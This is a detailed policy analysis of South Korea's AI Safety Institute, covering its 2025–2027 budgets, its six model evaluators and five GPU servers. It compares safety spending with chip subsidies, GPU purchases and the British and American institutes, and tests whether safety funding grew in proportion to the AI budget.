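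Another legislator's figures support the first reading, suggesting that the ₩8.9 billion is for the institute alone and that the research programme continued. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the science ministry's whole safety and trust budget, which includes model testing and measures against deepfakes, would rise by about 36% to ₩27.4 billion in the 2027 proposal. That implies a budget of roughly ₩20.1 billion in 2026. If this includes the institute's ₩8.9 billion, the remaining ₩11.2 billion is almost the same as the research programme received in 2025, though the match could be a coincidence.

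The institute's 2027 budget probably won't exceed the ₩27.4 billion, since its money should be part of that total. If the institute kept its 2026 share of about 44%, it would receive around ₩12 billion. No published source confirms that, and the increase could just as well go to research projects or work on deepfakes.

The ministry's short outline of the budget that the Assembly passed in December 2026 gave totals only for large items, and neither SBS nor The Korea Times reported an amount for the institute. The Assembly added a net ₩81.5 billion to the ministry's proposal, about nine times the institute's 2026 budget, but there is no public account of how that money was divided.

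Even the published totals are not exact enough to help. When the ministry announced its 2027 budget proposal in September, it put its AI funding at ₩9.4211 trillion, but the data it gave the legislator in October put it at ₩9.4308 trillion. The difference of ₩9.7 billion is more than the institute received in all of 2026.

### Six people who test models

The institute planned to have 18 staff by January 2025 and had 21 in the first half of that year. It was still recruiting and hoped to reach 30 by the end of 2025. No total for 2026 has been published, so it is not clear whether it reached 30.

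The most recent figure, from Lee Jeong-heon's data, covers only the evaluation office, which had seven people in September 2026. One dealt with law and standards, and the other six tested models. If the institute did reach 30 staff, those six were a fifth of the total. The others presumably work on policy, safety technology, international relations and administration, and some of the technology staff may help with tests. Six is therefore a fair count of the people whose main job is evaluation, but it understates the institute's technical staff.

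The evaluators run a model themselves to test whether it could help with hacking, whether it gives out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around the developer's safeguards. Someone who can judge the hacking tests probably can't judge the biological ones. With six people, there can be only one or two specialists for each kind of test, and losing one could stop that testing altogether.

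Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that he wants private companies to take on the tests in each field while the institute helps them reach an international standard. Different risks call for different experts, he said, such as AI that helps people make dangerous chemicals and AI that gets teenagers addicted. The institute would then need fewer evaluators, but it would need staff who could check other people's evaluations, and public money to pay for those evaluations if the companies being tested didn't. Some Korean companies already sell such tests. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, visited one of them, Selectstar, as well as the institute, which the newspaper described as building the national system for AI safety evaluation.

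### Five GPU servers

The institute uses five GPU servers, two of which it rents from a private cloud company. Lee's data don't give the type of chip. A standard server for AI work holds eight GPUs, so the institute probably uses about 40. Each team in the state's foundation model competition was probably due to get about 1,000 GPUs.

Testing a model takes far less computing than developing one, because running a model takes much less than training it. The institute's five servers are enough to test a small or medium-sized model many times, but the largest models are harder to test. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if the computer stores each parameter in one byte, and twice that if it uses two. A server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes. If the institute's servers are of that type, one copy of the model would occupy two to four of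 the five. Lee's office said the institute couldn't adequately test models of that size or models without safeguards.

This applies to models that the institute runs on its own machines, such as those whose developers publish the weights (the trained parameters). When a developer gives testers access over the internet, the model runs on the developer's computers, so the institute needs much less hardware but depends on the developer's cooperation. Kim regards this dependence as one of the institute's main problems.

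AI agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of only answering questions, cost more to test. The institute used to be able to give a model a list of questions and mark the replies. Kim said testers have to watch an agent work through a whole task in a simulated environment. In a cyber test, for example, the agent has to find a weakness, enter a system and reach its target. Each run takes longer than a single question, and testers have to repeat it.

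More hardware would quickly use up the institute's budget at the government's prices. The OECD database records that the science ministry announced ₩1.46 trillion for 13,000 GPUs in July 2025, or about ₩112 million each. Forty GPUs at that price would cost ₩4.5 billion, half of the institute's 2026 budget. The two rented servers would cost about ₩1.3 billion a year, or 14% of the budget, at the ₩80 million a year per GPU that the ministry seems to have assumed for the model teams. The institute may pay less, since its servers could be older. It might also qualify for time on the GPUs that the ministry has bought, because research bodies are among the intended users, but Lee's data include only the five servers.

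### What the institute has done

Kim thinks the institute's main achievement is that it can now look for risks in an AI system before people start using it. His examples are the clearest evidence of what the evaluators do, but he is the institute's director and gave no results.

The institute carried out the safety evaluation for the state's foundation model project. This is probably its most important domestic work, because the government plans to use Korean models in public services. It's unclear how much the results mattered. The competition's second stage had no points for safety, though the experts may still have considered the institute's findings.

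It also helped assess AI systems before Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging service, and the National Assembly started using them. Kim did not name the systems or say whether either organisation changed anything afterwards. The institute cannot approve or stop a product. It gives its findings to companies and the government, which decide whether to release the product or restrict a dangerous function. Without published findings, outsiders can't tell whether these assessments made the systems safer. The American centre for AI standards, by contrast, published its July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

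Korea has good reason to run such tests itself even when a model has passed tests abroad. Kim pointed out that the same model can score differently on safety in Korean and in English. A safeguard that detects a dangerous request in English may miss it in Korean, and foreign testers are unlikely to check for this. Kim also wants other countries to accept Korean results, so companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market.

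The institute and a Singaporean research body jointly studied how to test the safety of AI agents. By mid-2025 it had also drawn up a framework for safety evaluation with the American, British and Japanese institutes. It belongs to the international network of safety institutes, which started in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members. At the Korean institute's opening, Kim said that Korea had promised to sign cooperation agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan. Shared methods are especially useful to a small institute, which can use tests it couldn't afford to develop alone.

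The institute is the centre of South Korea's AI Safety Consortium, 24 companies, universities and research bodies that signed an agreement on the day the institute opened. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that the members would develop and try out safety frameworks together, cooperate on technology, and study policy, including how to respond to international rules. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so it probably doesn't oblige anyone to supply money or staff. The consortium gives the institute access to expertise it doesn't have, but some members may be companies whose models it should test.

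The consortium contributed to the Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report that the institute released in March 2026. The report reviews the scientific evidence on AI risks. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) says that the institute's own experts produced the edition, focusing on accurate and consistent terms, and added Korean examples from consortium members. The 2026 edition of the original was already out by then, and the institute promised to publish a Korean version later.

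The institute also publishes an *AI Safety Forecast Report* every three months. For the fourth issue, published in May 2026, it analysed news reports from February to April to find which terms were most closely connected to the others, and experts used the results to write scenarios. "Governance" was the first term to rank top on all three measures. The institute saw this as a sign that the debate had moved from who leads on AI safety to how to make it work. The method takes few resources, which suits a small staff, but it measures what journalists write about and can't show which risks are growing.

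Since November 2026 the institute has had help from 80 members of the public, whom it and the science ministry recruited to report errors and dangerous behaviour in AI products. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its evaluations and research, and passes them to the companies responsible for the products. In early 2027 at the soonest, it plans to open a website where anyone can report harm from AI and either get information or be directed to the responsible authority. The media regulator already has a project to run its own platform for reporting AI risks, with a 2026 budget of ₩278 million, equal to about 3% of the institute's budget that year.

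## How large is the gap when like is compared with like?

In 2025 South Korea's investment and research tax credits for its largest business groups cost about 485 times as much as running the AI Safety Institute. The GPUs it bought that year cost about 200 times the institute's operating budget, and a year's discount on its low-interest chip loans was worth about six times that budget. The gap between spending on public computing and the safety institute's budget is about ten times as wide in South Korea as in Britain. The comparison with the United States is less clear.

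### Why 4,600 to 1 misleads

The ₩33 trillion chip package is about 4,600 times the institute's ₩7.2 billion budget, but the package covers about three years and the budget covers one. Spread evenly, the package comes to ₩11 trillion a year, or about 1,500 times the institute's budget.

The state also expects most of the money back. The package's separate items add up to ₩32.4 trillion, slightly less than the headline figure. Of that, ₩20.4 trillion is loans and ₩1.1 trillion is for buying shares, which leaves about ₩10.9 trillion for research, training, infrastructure and grants. That is ₩3.6 trillion a year, or about 500 times the institute's operating budget. The new money alone, at most ₩7 trillion across the two announcements, gives a ratio of about 320.

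These corrections all reduce the ratio, but the ₩33 trillion also leaves out tax credits, the largest form of support. A fair comparison has to include their cost for a single year.

### The yearly ratios

The table gives yearly costs to the state in billions of won. It also shows each cost as a multiple of the institute's 2025 operating budget of ₩7.21 billion, and of the ₩18.8 billion that also includes the separate safety research programme. The loan rows use an assumed interest rate one percentage point below the market rate.

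| Cost to the state in one year | Against the operating budget | Against operations plus research | Years compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax credits for the largest business groups, 2025 | 3,500 ÷ 7.21 = 485 | 3,500 ÷ 18.8 = 186 | Same year |
| The same credits, 2026 forecast | 10,000 ÷ 7.21 = 1,387 | 10,000 ÷ 18.8 = 532 | 2026 against 2025 |
| Interest saved on the ₩4.25 trillion of chip loans planned for 2025 | 42.5 ÷ 7.21 = 6 | 42.5 ÷ 18.8 = 2 | Same year |
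| Interest saved if the state lent all ₩20.4 trillion | 204 ÷ 7.21 = 28 | 204 ÷ 18.8 = 11 | Full programme against 2025 |
| GPU purchase announced in July 2025 | 1,460 ÷ 7.21 = 202 | 1,460 ÷ 18.8 = 78 | Same year |
| Computing line in the 2026 budget | 2,084 ÷ 7.21 = 289 | 2,084 ÷ 18.8 = 111 | 2026 against 2025 |

The institute's own budget rose to ₩8.9 billion in 2026. That year, the tax credits were 1,124 times as large as its budget, and computing spending was 234 times as large.

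The tax figures, from 김 of the news agency Newspim, cover all industries, so the ratio for chips alone is lower. The overall ratio more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, mainly because of the chip boom.

A narrower measure counts only the tax revenue that the government expected to lose through the 2023 K-Chips Act. Before the Act passed, the finance ministry forecast that it would cut taxes on strategic industries by ₩6.4 trillion over 2024–26, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Significant Increase in Tax Credits for Large Semiconductor Companies... 8% to 15%*. It expected ₩3.65 trillion of that in 2024, which leaves about ₩1.4 trillion a year for 2025 and 2026, or 190 times the institute's operating budget. The ministry made this forecast before the 2023 slump left Samsung with no tax to pay and before the Assembly raised the tax credit rate for chips again in 2025, so the actual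 cost has probably come later and been higher.

Counting loans at face value makes the gap look much larger. Global Trade Alert's *Launch of 2025 Industrial Bank of Korea semiconductor low-interest loan program*, an entry in a database of trade measures, records a plan to lend ₩4.25 trillion in 2025. (The lender was probably the Korea Development Bank, whose Korean name literally means "industrial bank".) The loans total 589 times the institute's budget, but the discount on them is worth only about 1% of their face value.

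*$12.2 bil. in loans to be available at lowest rate for chipmakers* (The Korea Times, 2024) puts the programme's interest-rate discounts at 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. Across that range, the ratio for the 2025 loans is 5 to 9.

Daum's *Gov't announces $12B low-interest loan package for chip industry* described the ₩2 trillion that the state set aside for the lending as money to cover the low rate. Most of it is more likely to be capital that stays in the bank and protects it against bad loans, because a discount of 1.5 points on ₩17 trillion costs only ₩765 billion over three years. If the state did spend the full ₩2 trillion over three years, the yearly cost would rise to ₩667 billion, or 92 times the institute's budget.

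The computing line needs two adjustments. 유 (2026), in *내년 정부 예산 3대 메가프로젝트·AI·7대 시드 프로젝트에 집중*, described the line as money for strengthening the country's AI computing resources, which include more than GPUs. GPUs also last for several years, whereas the institute spends its operating budget within the year. If the equipment lasted four years, the 2026 purchase would cost about ₩521 billion a year, or 59 times the institute's 2026 budget. This lower ratio would hold only if the state stopped buying. If it bought the same amount every year, the annual cost, including that of equipment bought earlier, would reach the full ₩2.08 trillion by the fourth year.

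A rough total for 2025 is ₩7.2 trillion, counting a third of the package's ₩10.9 trillion, the tax credits and the interest saved. That is about 1,000 times the institute's operating budget, or about 1,200 times with the GPU purchase included. Against the ₩18.8 billion, the ratios are about 380 and 460. These figures are based on even spending of the package over three years, but the state probably spent less in the first.

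In an October 2026 press article, 박 reported a legislator's comparison of the science ministry's proposed 2027 budget for performance and infrastructure with its proposed budget for safety and trust. The ratio was 224 to 1, but both categories are broader than those in the table.

### Two smaller yardsticks

Smaller state projects give a better sense of the institute's size than ratios in the hundreds. Each of the three teams left in the state's foundation model competition is due to receive six months' use of GPUs, worth about ₩40 billion. The institute's whole budget for 2026 would rent one team's GPUs for about 40 days. Together, the teams are due to receive ₩120 billion of computing over the half-year, about 27 times the institute's budget of about ₩4.5 billion for the same period, which covers testing the teams' models as well as its other work.

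The National AI Research Institute, another public research body that works on AI, had a 2026 budget of ₩40 billion, 4.5 times the safety institute's, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). It was due to open in Daejeon in June 2026 and to test "AI research colleagues", systems that help scientists design experiments, analyse data and interpret results.

This comparison is the closest match in kind, since both bodies belong to the state research system and both budgets are direct spending for the same year. The new body's first budget has to cover premises and computers, so the ratio would be smaller in later years. But the body was due to operate for only about half of 2026, so a full year could cost more.

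### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the usual standard for comparison. It puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Mint, an Indian newspaper, called it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models and put the budget of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $10 million a year.

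Mint also mentioned £240 million that the British institute received from the government in 2025. That is 3.6 times its annual budget of £66 million, so it probably covers several years, and adding the two figures would count some money twice.

The table uses the figures that Lee Jeong-heon's office released in September 2026, as 김 of ZDNet Korea reported them. These are the easiest to compare because the office had already converted them to won.

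| Country | Budget, 2026 | Reported staff | What the staff figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | ₩8.9 billion | 6 | People who test models, without the office's legal specialist |
| United States | ₩23.2 billion | 34, planned to reach 80 | Evaluation staff, with no breakdown by role |
| Japan | over ₩80 billion | 31, planned to reach 60 in 2026 and later 200 | Evaluation staff, with no breakdown by role |
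| Britain | ₩121.6 billion | about 200 | Everyone at the institute |

On these figures, the British institute's budget is 13.7 times the Korean one's and the American centre's is 2.6 times, but the American figure is doubtful. Mint's figure of $10 million is worth ₩13 billion to ₩15 billion at 2026 exchange rates, only 1.5 to 1.7 times the Korean budget and well below the ₩23.2 billion from Lee's office. The two sources may cover different years, or Lee's office may have included money from elsewhere in the American standards agency that hosts the centre. The Japanese figure is for "related" budgets after a supplement, so it may include more than Japan's institute.

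The institutes also pay for different things. The British one funds outside researchers through more than £15 million in grants, and it studies how to test AI systems and keep them under human control. The Korean research programme resembles those grants more than the institute's own operations. Korea spent ₩18.8 billion in 2025 including the programme. The British budget that year was 6.6 times that amount, and 17 times what Korea spent without the programme.

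Larger economies might also be expected to spend more. Britain's economy is about twice the size of Korea's, but relative to the size of the economy, its institute still receives about seven times as much as Korea's in 2026. The American economy is roughly sixteen times the size of Korea's, while the American centre receives at most 2.6 times as much as the Korean institute. Relative to the size of its economy, Korea therefore spends at least six times as much on its institute as the United States does on its centre.

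The staff counts of 200 for Britain, 34 for the United States and 6 for Korea are less useful for comparing evaluators than they look. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) lists all three as evaluation staff, which suggests that Britain has 33 evaluators for each one in Korea. But the British institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, and some of them do research instead of testing models. If the technical staff number about 100, Britain has at most about 17 evaluators for each one in Korea, and possibly far fewer.

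Total staff is the only measure available for both institutes on the same basis. Britain's institute had 130 people at the end of 2024, including 60 researchers, according to ZDNet Korea. Korea's had 21 in the first half of 2025, a ratio of about six to one. If the Korean institute reached its target of 30, the ratio in September 2026 was about seven to one.

The British institute's 2026 budget is also larger per employee, at about ₩610 million, compared with about ₩300 million at the Korean institute if it has 30 staff. The difference could pay for higher salaries, grants or testing costs.

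### Is Korea's ratio unusual?

The British figures suggest that not every government has a gap as large as Korea's between spending on AI computing and spending on testing AI. Britain's institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, through a national AI research service and a programme to build a very large supercomputer. That is 23 times its annual budget, compared with a ratio of 234 for Korea in 2026.

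Britain's £1.5 billion is spread over several years, so its yearly ratio of computing to safety spending is lower than 23. To match Korea's ratio, Britain would have to spend about £15 billion on public computing in one year, ten times the total for the whole programme. Even if the research programme is counted as part of Korea's safety spending, the 2025 GPU purchase was 78 times that spending.

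Most of this difference comes from the institutes' budgets. At the exchange rate Lee's office used, £1.5 billion is about ₩2.8 trillion, only a third more than Korea spent on computing in 2026 alone. If the British money covered five years, Korea's yearly computing budget would be nearly four times Britain's, but Britain's institute would still have almost fourteen times the budget of Korea's.

The British institute's £66 million understates its resources, since it presumably doesn't have to buy all the computing it has access to. The Korean institute has only its five GPU servers.

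The American ratio is harder to calculate, because several federal agencies buy computing for AI along with other scientific work, and private companies own most of the country's AI data centres. To match Korea's ratio of 234, federal agencies would have to spend $2.3 billion a year on AI computing if the centre's budget is $10 million, or about $4 billion if it is ₩23.2 billion. Whether they spend that much depends on how much of the spending on general scientific supercomputers counts as AI spending.

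Chip support gives a cruder comparison. The Korean industry ministry's undated figures for government chip support are ₩80 trillion in the United States and ₩85 trillion in Japan. Dividing these by each country's institute budget gives about 3,400 for the United States (6,000 if the US centre receives only $10 million) and at most 1,100 for Japan. The same calculation for Korea, ₩33 trillion divided by ₩8.9 billion, gives 3,700. These ratios have the same faults as the original 4,600, but the faults apply to all three countries. The ratios suggest that Korea resembles the United States, which also spends heavily on its chip industry and little on public testing.

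### Does a large ratio matter?

A chip plant costs trillions of won, while a safety test needs a few specialists and some computers, so the ratio between their budgets should be large. ZDNet Korea reported that five officials ran the GPU purchases and the computing centre, which works out to about ₩1 trillion per official. Five might be too few, but spending on their salaries need not match spending on GPUs.

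This objection is strongest for the chip subsidies. Another SK hynix plant creates no extra work for the institute, because the institute tests AI models and most Korean memory chips go into other countries' computers. The tax credits could double without making Korea any less safe. The figure of 485 in the table is some evidence of the government's priorities, but not that the institute needs more money.

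The objection is weaker for GPUs, because the state gives them to the teams whose models the institute tests. Even so, the testing work doesn't grow in proportion to the GPUs. If the government doubled each team's GPUs, the institute would still have three models to test and could reuse many of its methods. But a model trained with more computing is usually more capable, so it may need new tests for abilities that earlier models lacked.

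The American centre is some evidence that testing can be cheap. With 34 people and a budget of at most ₩23.2 billion, it tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for cyber and biological risks and for ways around its safeguards. But the British institute tests similar risks with far more money, which suggests the opposite. Neither case settles how much Korea needs. Kim Myung-joo, the Korean institute's director, told ZDNet Korea in September 2026 that Britain was ahead of everyone in evaluation and that his institute was trying to catch up, which implies that he thinks the extra resources matter.

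The main reply to the objection is that testing AI agents costs much more than testing chatbots. The rough numbers here are invented to illustrate the difference. A chatbot test might have 1,000 questions, each answered in 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), for a total of 1 million tokens. An agent test might have 50 tasks, each attempted ten times, with 2 million tokens per attempt because the agent has to plan, use software and correct its mistakes. That comes to 1 billion tokens. If a million tokens cost ₩15,000, the chatbot test costs ₩15,000 and the agent test ₩15 million.

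An institute that ran such tests on 20 models in five risk areas would spend ₩1.5 billion a year on computing. Checking what the agents did in those 100 tests, at half an hour per attempt, would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 14 people. The Korean institute now has six people testing models. Software could do much of the checking, but people would still have to review the difficult cases and build the simulated environments. If the 14 people cost ₩100 million each, computing and staff would total about ₩2.9 billion, a third of the institute's 2026 budget and 0.14% of the state's budget line for computing.

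The cost would also grow with the length of the tasks. If agents worked ten times as long on each attempt, the computing alone would cost ₩15 billion a year, more than the institute's whole budget. That cost would still be less than 1% of what the state set aside for AI computing in 2026.

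## Did safety funding rise in proportion to the AI budget?

Safety funding has grown more slowly than the AI budget in every comparison possible with the published figures. The government's AI budget tripled from ₩3.3 trillion in 2025 to ₩9.9 trillion in 2026, while the AI Safety Institute's budget grew by about 23%. Under the 2027 proposal, the science ministry's funding for AI safety and trust would rise by 36%, compared with 116% for models, computing and data.

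How far safety funding fell behind is less clear, because it depends on whether the 2025 figure includes that year's supplementary budgets and on what counts as safety spending.

### The AI budget from 2025 to 2027

Officials who say the AI budget tripled are comparing original budgets, which exclude supplementary money. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, made this comparison in January 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *류제명 차관 "국가 AI 기술력, G3 수준으로 끌어올려야* (2026). MLex's *South Korea's 2026 budget sets 206 percent rise in funding for AI* (2025) used the same base, since a 206% rise from ₩3.3 trillion gives the ₩10.1 trillion the government proposed.

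Asia Business Daily (2025) also compared the proposal with the 2025 budget including its supplement, and found an increase of ₩4.4832 trillion. This means the AI budget had already reached about ₩5.66 trillion in 2025. The enacted 2026 budget was only 75% larger.

| AI budget, all ministries | Amount | Multiple of the original 2025 budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, original | ₩3.3 trillion | 1.0 |
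| 2025, with supplementary money (arithmetic) | ₩5.66 trillion | 1.7 |
| 2026, proposed | ₩10.14 trillion | 3.1 |
| 2026, enacted | ₩9.9 trillion | 3.0 |
| 2027, proposed (arithmetic) | about ₩16.5 trillion | 5.0 |
| 2027, enacted | ₩9.4 trillion for the science ministry; no total reported | unknown |

The smaller rise in 2026 doesn't mean that safety funding did better. The first supplementary budget of 2025 gave the science ministry's AI projects ₩1.84 trillion, including ₩1.62 trillion for computing. None of the 14 budget lines for these projects was for safety, so most of that year's extra AI money went to things other than safety.

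The 2027 total, calculated from the science ministry's 57% share, would be 67% higher than in 2026. President Lee Jae-myung told the Assembly in November 2026 that AI investment would nearly double, according to Okaz's *كوريا ستضاعف إنفاقها على الذكاء الاصطناعي والرقائق بحلول عام 2027* (2026). That better describes the science ministry's own AI budget, which would rise 85% under the 2027 proposal, from the ₩5.0938 trillion that 이 of Newspim reported for 2026.

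The budget that the Assembly passed on 2 December 2026 may have changed the AI total. The parties cut project spending from the new Future Fund from ₩45.4 trillion to ₩39 trillion, according to 세계일보's *825조 규모 내년도 예산안, 국회 본회의 통과…역대 최대 순증* (2026). The science ministry expected ₩8.3 trillion from this fund, but The Korea Times reported after the vote that the ministry's AI budget was ₩9.4 trillion, the same as in the proposal. Any cut to AI probably fell on other ministries, which had about ₩7.1 trillion for AI in the proposal. The government can also change up to 20% of the fund's spending plan without going back to the Assembly. For the science ministry's ₩8.3 trillion, that would be ₩1.7 trillion, about 60 times the ministry's safety and trust budget.

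Some of the growth may come from relabeling existing projects. The National Assembly Budget Office counted 738 AI projects in a January 2026 report, more than twice as many as a year before. This was the first year the government officially added up its AI spending, so ministries probably didn't compile the 2025 figure in the same way. The 2026 totals also vary by source. For the industry ministry, ZDNet Korea reported ₩1.7 trillion, based on the National AI Strategy Committee's published list, while the National Assembly Futures Institute's report gave ₩1.1 trillion.

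Relabelling can't explain most of the increase, though. The science ministry's computing line received nothing in the original 2025 budget and ₩2.08 trillion in 2026. That line alone raised the AI budget by 63%, far more than the institute's budget grew.

### How the test works

The test divides the growth of safety money by the growth of AI money. Growth here means the new amount divided by the old one:

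(new safety money ÷ old safety money) ÷ (new AI money ÷ old AI money)

A result of 1 means that safety money grew in proportion to AI money. If AI money triples from ₩100 billion to ₩300 billion while safety money grows by half, from ₩10 billion to ₩15 billion, the result is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5. The result always equals safety's new share of AI money divided by its old share, which in this example is 5% divided by 10%.

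Dividing the percentage increase in safety money by the percentage increase in AI money would give a different answer. In this example, safety money rose by 50% and AI money by 200%, which gives 0.25, although safety kept half of its share. That method also fails when AI money doesn't grow, because it divides by zero.

The result doesn't show whether safety's starting share was sensible. It also means little when the starting amount is tiny, because even a small grant then looks like fast growth. The science ministry classed no money as safety and trust in 2023, so nobody can calculate a result for 2023–24.

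One reason to judge safety funding by proportional growth is that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has endorsed something close to it. In September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies were calling for slower development, Bae replied on social media that Korea could not slow down, because a country that is catching up is in a different position from one that already leads. But he also wrote that technical and legal safety measures had to speed up along with the technology, and that Korea needed brakes that work as well as an accelerator.

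Money is only one part of that standard, since a law or a set of guidelines can improve safety at little cost. A result below 1 means that safety received a smaller share of the money, but not necessarily that Korean AI became more dangerous.

### From 2025 to 2026

The institute's budget rose 23%, from ₩7.21 billion to ₩8.9 billion, while the AI budget tripled from its original 2025 level. The institute's share of the AI budget therefore fell to 41% of what it had been, or 71% if the 2025 AI budget includes supplementary money. To keep its share, the institute would have needed ₩21.6 billion, or ₩12.6 billion with the supplementary money included.

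The lower result is the better measure of the whole period. The higher one starts after the AI budget had already grown by 71% during 2025, so it leaves out the months when safety funding fell furthest behind the AI budget. Both results assume that the institute's two budget figures cover the same things, which is likely but not certain.

The institute's budget grew by 23%, while the total government budget proposed for 2026 was 8.1% above the year before.

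The safety and trust budget would be the better figure to test because it covers more than the institute's own budget. It was about ₩20.1 billion in 2026, but press reports of the ministry's data don't give an amount for 2025. The nearest substitute is the ₩18.8 billion that the ministry spent that year on the institute and the separate safety research programme. To keep pace with the AI budget, that would have had to triple to about ₩56 billion in 2026, measured against the original AI budget, or grow 75% to ₩33 billion, measured against the larger one. The 2026 amount was only 7% more than the substitute, which gives results of 0.36 and 0.61 respectively. The ₩27.4 billion proposed for 2027 is still below both amounts.

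This substitute may be wrong, since the ministry could have counted some of the research money elsewhere, but the tripling can be checked without it. For safety and trust money to have tripled to ₩20.1 billion, the 2025 amount would have to be ₩6.7 billion or less, and the institute's operations alone cost ₩7.21 billion. If the category includes the institute, as its definition suggests, the money can't have tripled.

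Safety funding kept pace with the AI budget, measured against the larger 2025 base, only if the 2025 safety budget was ₩11.5 billion or less. That is possible only if the ministry left most of the research programme out of the safety category in 2025.

### The 224-to-1 comparison

Lee Ju-hee, a ruling-party legislator on the Assembly's science committee, published the most detailed comparison on 6 October 2026, the day the committee audited the science ministry. She used the ministry's data on its AI money in the 2027 budget proposal. According to her comparison, ₩6.149 trillion, or 65.2% of that money, was for performance and infrastructure, which covers developing models, computing and data. Another ₩27.4 billion, or 0.3%, was for safety and trust, which covers testing and verifying models, red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses), measures against deepfakes,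 and ethics and impact assessments. The amount for performance and infrastructure was 224 times the amount for safety and trust.

The percentages are shares of the ministry's AI money. 박's article calls the ₩9.4308 trillion total the ministry's budget, but the ministry's whole proposed budget was ₩29.6 trillion. About ₩3.25 trillion of the AI money belongs to neither category and probably pays mostly for AI services, training and the use of AI in industry.

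Lee's growth rates imply the 2026 amounts below, which are arithmetic and not published budget lines.

| Science ministry AI money | 2026 (arithmetic) | 2027 proposal | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance and infrastructure | ₩2.85 trillion | ₩6.149 trillion | 116% |
| Safety and trust | ₩20.1 billion | ₩27.4 billion | 36% |
| Ratio | 141 to 1 | 224 to 1 | |

For 2026–27, safety funding grew by a factor of 1.36, while performance and infrastructure funding grew by a factor of 2.16. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.63, so safety funding fell by more than a third relative to performance and infrastructure funding in a single budget.

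Lee's figures put the ratio of the AI budget to safety funding at 36 to 1 in 2024 and 141 to 1 in 2026. Relative to the AI budget, safety funding therefore fell by about three-quarters over that time, whatever the missing 2025 figure was. That figure would only show how much of the decline came in each year. Much of it may have come in 2025, because the ₩1.62 trillion for computing in that year's first supplementary budget was 86 times the ₩18.8 billion spent on the institute and safety research.

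The result for 2026–27 is less severe when all AI spending is included, because services, training and industrial projects grew more slowly than computing. Every row of the table uses the same safety and trust budget, and only the AI spending changes. The last row is the least exact because it compares one ministry's safety budget with every ministry's AI spending.

| AI money used for comparison | Growth, 2026–27 | Test result | Safety and trust budget needed for a result of 1 |
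| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science ministry, performance and infrastructure | 2.16 times | 0.63 | ₩43.5 billion |
| Science ministry, all AI | 1.85 times | 0.74 | ₩37.3 billion |
| All ministries, all AI | 1.67 times | 0.81 | ₩33.6 billion |

A defender of the budget could argue that a large equipment purchase distorts the comparison, since a state that buys 10,000 GPUs in one year may not do so in the next. The state's computing budget rises from ₩2.08 trillion to ₩3.85 trillion in 2027, and Lee noted that this amount alone is 140 times the safety and trust budget. The budget for data to train Korean models rises even faster, from ₩30 billion to ₩800 billion.

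Removing both lines, however, raises the test result only from 0.63 to 0.66, because the rest of the performance and infrastructure money still roughly doubles, from about ₩0.73 trillion to ₩1.5 trillion. The GPU purchase alone doesn't explain why safety money grew slowly relative to this category.

Safety and trust funding rose by 36%, a large increase compared with the 12.8% growth in the whole government budget under the same proposal. However, the programme is young, and new programmes usually grow fast from a small base. The increase is ₩7.3 billion, while the ministry's total AI funding rose by ₩4.3 trillion.

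Safety and trust would have needed only ₩16.1 billion more than the government proposed, or 0.17% of the ministry's AI money, to keep pace even with performance and infrastructure, where the gap is largest. That is about as much as four products in the AX-Sprint 300 programme could receive at the maximum grant of ₩4 billion each. A shortage of public money therefore probably doesn't explain the low growth. The ministry may have had no suitable projects ready, or it may have ranked other things higher.

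### Two projects out of 533

Korea JoongAng Daily found a much larger gap in 2026. It examined 533 AI projects in that year's budget, and only two directly mentioned AI's harmful effects and set aside money to deal with them. The Korea Media and Communications Commission, the media regulator, runs both. One is a ₩278 million platform for reporting problems such as false answers and criminal misuse. The other is a ₩1.14 billion project to gather evidence about the social risks and opportunities of new technologies, threats to users' rights and the need for government intervention.

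Together they cost about ₩1.4 billion, or 0.014% of the ₩9.9 trillion AI budget. The ratio is about 7,000 to 1.

This count excludes the institute, whose 2026 budget was more than six times the two projects' combined budget. The newspaper looked for projects that name the harm directly, while the science ministry usually describes its work as being about safety, reliability and trust. The institute's money may also appear in the list under a broader project. The count is therefore good evidence of how the government presents its AI projects, but it greatly understates state spending on safety.

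Lee's comparison may miss some harms. Hahn So-won, a psychology professor at Seoul National University, told the newspaper that using AI can weaken people's ability to learn and damage their relationships, and that Korean research on its social and emotional effects was extremely limited. A social sciences professor said long-term studies of AI's risks struggle to win funding because they don't make money quickly. The institute's tests for hacking or dangerous biological information wouldn't detect the effects Hahn described, which appear only after people have used a product for a long time.

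### What counts as safety money

The science ministry disputed the newspaper's narrow count. An official said that one project in the 2027 proposal would demonstrate and expand measures against AI's harmful effects, and that there were "more if projects aimed at ensuring AI safety and reliability are included". The official did not list the projects or give any amounts.

This is a fair answer to the count of two projects, which is too narrow because it leaves out model testing. It doesn't answer Lee Ju-hee, because her category already includes testing, red-teaming, deepfakes and ethics, and the ministry supplied her data.

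The table shows how much the choice of definition matters within one year.

| Measure, 2026 | Safety money | AI money beside it | Ratio | What the safety figure leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projects that name AI's harms | ₩1.4 billion | ₩9.9 trillion, all ministries | about 7,000 to 1 | The institute, model testing and red-teaming |
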